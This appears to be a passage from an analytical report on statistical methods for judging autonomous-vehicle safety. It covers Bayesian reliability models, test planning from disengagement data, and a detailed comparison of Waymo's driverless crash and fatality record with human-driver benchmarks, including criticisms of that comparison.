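All the calculations so far use one failure rate for all roads. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) gives each set of operating conditions its own rate. The overall rate is the average of these, weighted by the share of miles the car drives in each. A company can then pool the whole fleet's record to estimate the rate for, say, wet city streets, and use each car's own mileage to estimate how often that car drives there.

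Popov's example has five cars and five kinds of road, and the accident rates are deliberately far higher than real ones. Each car drives 100 miles without an accident. The model's average rates, in accidents per 1,000 miles, work out as follows for two of them:

| | Before the 100 miles | After, using the car's own record | After, using the fleet's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, mostly on easy roads | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
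| Car 3, often on the hardest roads | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Car 3's estimated accident rate has risen even though it has had no accidents, because it drives nearly half its miles on the most dangerous kind of road. A fleet-wide average would not show this.

The model could help a company moving into a new city, since the company can keep the rate for each kind of road and change only the mix of roads. But the model needs a complete prior for every kind of road, a requirement that conservative Bayesian inference was meant to avoid. It also assumes that learning about one kind of road reveals nothing about the others, although a single fault could cause accidents on several. Popov searched American, British and German databases for real accident data to test the model and found none detailed enough.

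### Planning a test from disengagement records

Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, fitted the Weibull growth curve with a ceiling to Waymo's disengagements in California from December 2017 to November 2019, and used the result as the prior for planning a further test. A plan specifies how many cars to test, for how long, and how many disengagements to allow. Its *consumer's risk* is the probability that a car that passes is unacceptable, and its *producer's risk* is the probability that a car that fails is good.

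They first assumed that growth had finished and the rate was constant. At 210 miles a day, their limits amount to one disengagement in 13,100 miles for an unacceptable car and one in 16,200 for a good one. These plans all have a consumer's risk of 8.6%:

| Vehicle-days | Miles | Disengagements allowed | Producer's risk | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 687 | 144,000 | 10 | 18% | 64% |
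| 965 | 203,000 | 15 | 14% | 71% |
| 1,302 | 273,000 | 21 | 10% | 76% |

The consumer's risk is only 8.6% because the prior already makes a car at the unacceptable limit unlikely. The test contributes little, because a car exactly at that limit would have about 21 disengagements in 273,000 miles and would pass the longest of these tests more than half the time.

That prior depends on the growth curve. Over the two years Waymo averaged one disengagement in 12,100 miles, which is worse than the limit. Only the lower rate at the end of the curve is acceptable. Pan and colleagues later analysed the same two years and could not distinguish Waymo's improvement from chance.

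Zheng and colleagues also planned tests for a car that is still improving. In one plan, five cars drive for 157 days with at most 11 disengagements, and the claim covers the average disengagement rate over two years from the start of the test. The last 19 months are extrapolated. This is a sensible way to decide how much testing to do, but it would be weak evidence of safety even if disengagements were a good measure of danger.

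### Growth curves as prior evidence

Zhao and colleagues reject growth curves as direct evidence of safety, but they consider it appropriate to use a growth model's prediction as the prior belief in a conservative Bayesian argument. The assessor then tests the prediction against new miles, and the worst-case calculation limits what the assessor can conclude from it. This is the most defensible use of growth evidence in a safety case, but it has two practical difficulties.

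The Crow-AMSAA curve would have to follow hazardous situations, so someone would have to correct the disengagement logs for needless takeovers and unnoticed dangers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The software can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a hazard, and a log may record that it failed without recording how. They found that attempts to use such logs conservatively can still produce dangerously optimistic claims.

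The other difficulty is calibration. The prior has to be a bound such as "90% confident that the rate is below this value", and the model's past 90% bounds must have held about 90% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked growth models at high confidence levels. Zhao and colleagues tested their forecasts on 528 Waymo disengagements, and over that many cases a sound model's 99% bounds would fail only about five times. Those forecasts also concerned the next disengagement, thousands of miles away, while the prior in the 69-million-mile example concerns one death in 9 billion miles. The assessor also must not count the same miles twice, once to fit the curve and again as the clean record that confirms it.

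For a claim about deaths, most of the prior confidence has to come from outside the growth curve. Zhao and colleagues would draw it from a simple safety monitor, separate from the learned driving software, that engineers could verify by conventional methods, and from how similar systems performed after passing the same checks. Bishop and colleagues are more doubtful about road cars, because dangerous situations in traffic can be hard for a simple monitor to recognise, and how well it works depends on which mistakes the particular car makes. They also note that careful development has failed badly before. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

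By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 90% confidence would require eight earlier projects that used the same methods and all met the same goal. Showing that just one of them was 100 times safer than human drivers would take about 27 billion miles without a death. Without that history, or equally strong evidence from verification, an assessor has little reason to start above even odds, and at even odds the method requires as many miles as RAND's.

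## Crash records of driverless fleets compared with human drivers

A driverless fleet that carries passengers produces crash data, so an assessor does not have to estimate crashes from disengagements. If the operator also publishes its mileage, the assessor can compare the fleet's crash rate directly with that of human drivers, without a growth curve or a prior belief.

### The record to June 2026

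Waymo publishes its rider-only mileage and crash counts on a web page that it updates every few months. Through March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million rider-only miles. Compared with human drivers in the same places, they had 94% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 82% fewer that set off an airbag and 82% fewer that injured anyone. By the end of June the total was 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply these counts:

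| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Although three crashes is a small number, the 95% interval for the first row runs from an 85% to a 99% reduction. The 2025 test by Jäger and colleagues used 1.24 million miles, less than 0.5% of this distance.

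No other operator has a public record comparable to Waymo's. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other American companies do not provide their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, counted 1,434 automated-driving crashes in NHTSA's file for June 2025 to July 2026, of which 1,200 involved Waymo. Without mileage, these counts cannot show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous than its rivals.

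According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), Tesla reported no injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, but it redacts the descriptions of its crashes. Zoox reported five injury crashes and May Mobility two, some of them with a safety driver on board. The Chinese service Apollo Go said in February that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government releases no crash data.

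### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the types of road in its comparison, which exclude freeways.

Crash rates vary within a county and are generally higher in dense districts. Waymo therefore weights each district's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. If a company did half its driving downtown, the downtown crash rate would get half the weight in its benchmark.

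Police records also miss many crashes. NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human drivers' recorded injury-crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes. Its own record is probably more complete, because it has to report every injury or airbag crash to NHTSA, so the lack of a correction favours the human drivers.

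Crash rates for driverless and human-driven cars must also use the same unit. Suppose two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A Waymo that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done as well as those drivers, but looks twice as bad when compared with one crash in 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles per mile for both groups. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

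The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. If another car hits a Waymo from behind at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo, and the same rule applies to human drivers in the benchmark. But a vehicle counts only if something touched it, because police records leave out the others. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. A car trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the comparison excludes this crash, although it is among the clearest cases of a Waymo mistake in the reports that Understanding AI read.

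The method comes from peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, is a co-author. Boing Boing (2025) reports that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over that distance, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

### An outside check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurance institute, which has no part in Waymo's analysis, used a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They took the crash reports that driverless car companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, events off public roads and events with a person driving, which left 736 crashes. They then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for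 22% of the crashes, including 64 involving Waymos with no driver.

Those 64 crashes came in about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities and years had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower.

Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports there, and part of the gap comes from the police data. Waymo (2025) pointed out in its release notes that Californian police records systematically miss crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

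For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for less than half of that fivefold difference, even on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from geography, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Weighting is the better approach in principle, but it makes the size of the reduction depend heavily on the model. Waymo's injury rate was still 76% below the lower human figure, so the direction of the result does not depend on the model.

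### Disputes about the comparison

Zipper (January 2026) gathered the main criticisms of Waymo's record in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, said that nobody had published an unbiased analysis and that outsiders lacked the raw data. Piper (2026) replied in *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers* that anyone can download the crash reports and that independent journalists regularly check how Waymo classifies them. Piper is right about the crash data, and Teoh and colleagues have since published the outside analysis that Liu wanted, though they still had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

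Liu also objected that Waymos mostly drive on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Excluding freeways from the benchmark only partly answers this. A fifth of the human crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on roads with limits above 45 miles an hour, and none of Waymo's were. This may matter little for minor crashes, but crashes on faster roads are deadlier, so the difference probably makes Waymo look safer than it is in any comparison of deaths.

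Koopman pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no one on board to be hurt. In the insurance institute's sample, 25 of the 31 empty Waymos were in crashes that hurt nobody, compared with 18 of the 33 with passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had been as likely to cause injury as the others, there would have been about 29 crashes with known or possible injuries instead of 21. An adjustment of that size would turn an 82% reduction into one of about 75%. Waymo replies that its airbag crashes, which do not depend on whether anyone is inside, have fallen by the same proportion as its injury crashes.

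The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than the careful and competent driver described in the British and UN rules. Waymo says it cannot build a local benchmark of sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. It can account for the benefit of newer cars, though. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

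These objections reduce Waymo's advantage in injuries, but even together they come nowhere near removing it. The dispute about deaths is harder to settle.

### Counting the fatal crashes

The number of deaths depends on the counting rule. The rule here includes every crash that killed someone within 30 days and in which a car with no human driver had contact with another vehicle or person while in traffic, whoever was at fault. It leaves out the pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in 2018, since that car had a safety driver. Reyes lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos through August 2026:

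| Date | Place | What happened | Within the 271.3 million miles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2025 | San Francisco | A collision of several vehicles, one of them a Waymo. Early reports did not blame the Waymo. | Yes |
| 14 September 2025 | Tempe, near Phoenix | A motorcyclist hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and a second vehicle then struck the rider. | Yes |
| 7 August 2026 | Dallas | An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo. | No |

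The San Francisco collision was the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, according to NBC Bay Area. In the Dallas crash, according to Waymo's account in Alvarez (2026), *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, the car detected the pedestrian about 150 feet ahead and had slowed from 24 to about 5 miles an hour when he struck its left rear side. The total excludes the Dallas death because it came after June and Waymo's mileage covers only the five areas.

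A fourth crash may be added to the list. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported on 16 November that a crash involving two Waymos had left one person with life-threatening injuries.

Reyes, whose firm represents crash victims, cautions that nobody has established who caused any of the three deaths. But the available accounts suggest that other road users caused each one.

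### Two deaths and the few-failure test

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles and 3.0 in 271 million. Waymo had two fatal crashes by June. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, made a similar comparison in Zipper's article, when Waymo had driven 127 million miles with the same two crashes. He concluded that Waymo's death rate was higher than the average American driver's, which was about one death per 80 million miles.

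Chance alone could explain that result, because drivers with exactly the average death rate would have two or more deaths in 127 million miles 47% of the time. The comparison also mixes units, because Waymo's count includes any fatal crash involving one of its vehicles, even if two human drivers caused it, while the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved.

There are two ways to make the units match. One is to compare all of Waymo's fatal crashes with all the fatal crashes that human drivers are involved in. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 such involvements in 222 billion miles on surface streets in the same cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The other is to count only the deaths that Waymo's cars caused, which on present evidence is none, and compare them with the national death rate. That is roughly fair because a typical fatal crash has one driver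 mainly at fault. The formula for a test with few failures gives these results for 271.3 million miles:

| Comparison | Waymo's count | Expected at the human rate | Chance that a fleet no safer than human drivers would do this well | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes, against national deaths per mile | 2 | 3.0 | 43% | 578 million |
| All fatal crashes, against human involvements in the same cities | 2 | 6.0 | 6.3% | 286 million |
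| Only deaths that Waymo caused, against national deaths per mile | 0 | 3.0 | 5.2% | 275 million |

With matching units, Waymo narrowly misses 95% confidence in both comparisons. Both also favour Waymo more than they appear to. The human involvements include those of lorries and motorcycles, and those on fast suburban roads. The national rate includes some deaths of pedestrians and cyclists who made the fatal mistake themselves, and removing them would lower the benchmark. If no driver was at fault in a fifth of deaths, the mileage required in the last row would be 344 million.

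The fleet has probably passed both mileage thresholds since June, but it may have fallen short of one of them again. At about 4 million miles a week, it would have reached 275 million miles within days and 286 million in late July. The Dallas death came two weeks later, and three fatal crashes would raise the requirement to 352 million miles. An analyst who checked the total every month could have declared success in July and withdrawn the claim in August. Such an analyst would also pass too many dangerous fleets, which is the same reason a developer cannot extend a test after each death.

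Waymo has driven far enough to meet RAND's thresholds for crashes and injuries, including those for showing a 20% improvement. For deaths, it is close to RAND's shortest distance, 275 million miles, but that distance assumes no deaths, and Waymo meets that condition only if crashes that others caused are excluded. RAND's other distances for deaths run to billions of miles. Victor told Zipper that Waymo did not yet have the mileage for statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone, and Koopman thought a clear comparison would need about 2 billion miles.

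A regulator could still infer fewer deaths from fewer serious injuries. If deaths had fallen in the same proportion, Waymo's cars would have been in about 0.3 fatal crashes, but they were in two. In the human data, roughly one in ten crashes that seriously injure or kill someone is fatal. By Waymo's definition, both of its fatal crashes count among its three crashes of that severity. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being fatal, two or more of the three would be fatal about 3% of the time.

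The numbers are too small to prove that Waymo's crashes are unusually deadly, but they are a reason not to apply the 95% figure to deaths. A plausible explanation is that the cars have eliminated most of the crashes a driver can prevent, leaving a few violent ones that other people start. The evidence suggests that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers on the same streets, but it does not yet establish this at the usual level of confidence or show how much lower the rate is.

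### Old miles and current software

Waymo's mileage total combines every software release it has used without a driver. Koopman argued in Zipper's article that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo answers that researchers commonly pool different versions of a safety technology, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each.

Waymo's fleet now drives enough miles in one quarter to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers without pooling earlier data. Subtracting Waymo's March figures from its June figures shows that the cars drove 50.7 million miles and had 27 injury crashes in that quarter. The same subtraction on the benchmark gives about 160 injury crashes for human drivers. Waymo may have changed its software during those three months, but the result doesn't depend on miles from 2023. The cars also had no serious-injury crashes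 in the quarter, while human drivers would have had at least seven.

Deaths are still too rare to judge a fleet on one quarter. Even at the fatal crash rate of human drivers in the same cities, a fleet would have a 33% chance of getting through such a quarter without a fatal crash. Any claim about deaths therefore depends on the miles driven by earlier versions, and on the assumption that recent versions are no worse.

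### Growth curves as a monitor

A growth model could test part of that assumption by showing whether the crash rate is falling, steady or rising as the service expands. Teoh and colleagues listed Waymo's crash rate for each year but did not fit a growth curve. Waymo's hub reports cumulative totals, and Waymo has left trends over shorter periods for later.

The insurance institute's figures allow a rough fit. They imply one crash in about 0.9 million miles in 2021 and 2022 combined, 16 in about 9 million in 2023 and 47 in about 40 million in 2024. The Crow-AMSAA method for grouped data gives a β of about 0.88, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.64 to 1.12. The fitted curve gives 2, 14 and 48 crashes for the three periods, close to the actual numbers. The best estimate is slow improvement, but the data are also consistent with no improvement.

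Waymo's later totals extend the record, and separating them by area keeps a changing mix of cities from distorting the trend. The rates below are injury crashes per million miles:

| Area | Crashes to March 2026 | Rate | Crashes, April to June 2026 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46 | 0.57 | 6 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 47 | 0.70 | 8 | 0.52 |
| Los Angeles | 47 | 0.91 | 11 | 0.72 |
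| Austin | 11 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 5 | 0.93 | 2 | 0.62 |
| All five | 156 | 0.71 | 27 | 0.53 |

The rate fell in every area. If each area's rate had stayed the same, a total of 27 or fewer would have occurred about 7% of the time, so the fall is suggestive but not conclusive. Late or revised reports could also raise the latest count. Airbag crashes barely changed, at 0.28 per million miles against 0.30 before. When it announced the March figures, Waymo (2026) stressed how consistent its safety had been while the service grew, and the June figures support that. They show no sign of the jump in failures that Bishop and Bloomfield's theory predicts when software enters new conditions, although a quarter's data for five established areas would not reveal a brief jump in a newly opened district.

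A smooth curve responds slowly to a bad update, so a simple alarm based on the number of recent crashes would detect one better. At 4 million miles a week and 0.53 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would expect 8.5 injury crashes in four weeks. An alarm set to sound at 14 or more would go off by chance in about 5% of four-week periods. If an update doubled the crash rate, the alarm would sound within four weeks 80% of the time. Over the same distance, doubling the human rate of fatal crash involvement would raise the expected number of fatal crashes only from about 0.35 to 0.7, so an alarm based on deaths would almost certainly miss the change.

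The crash reports also give a rough idea of how far better software could lower the crash rate. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 in which the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Better driving software could do little about those 24. Eliminating all the others would reduce the rate to 31% of its present level.
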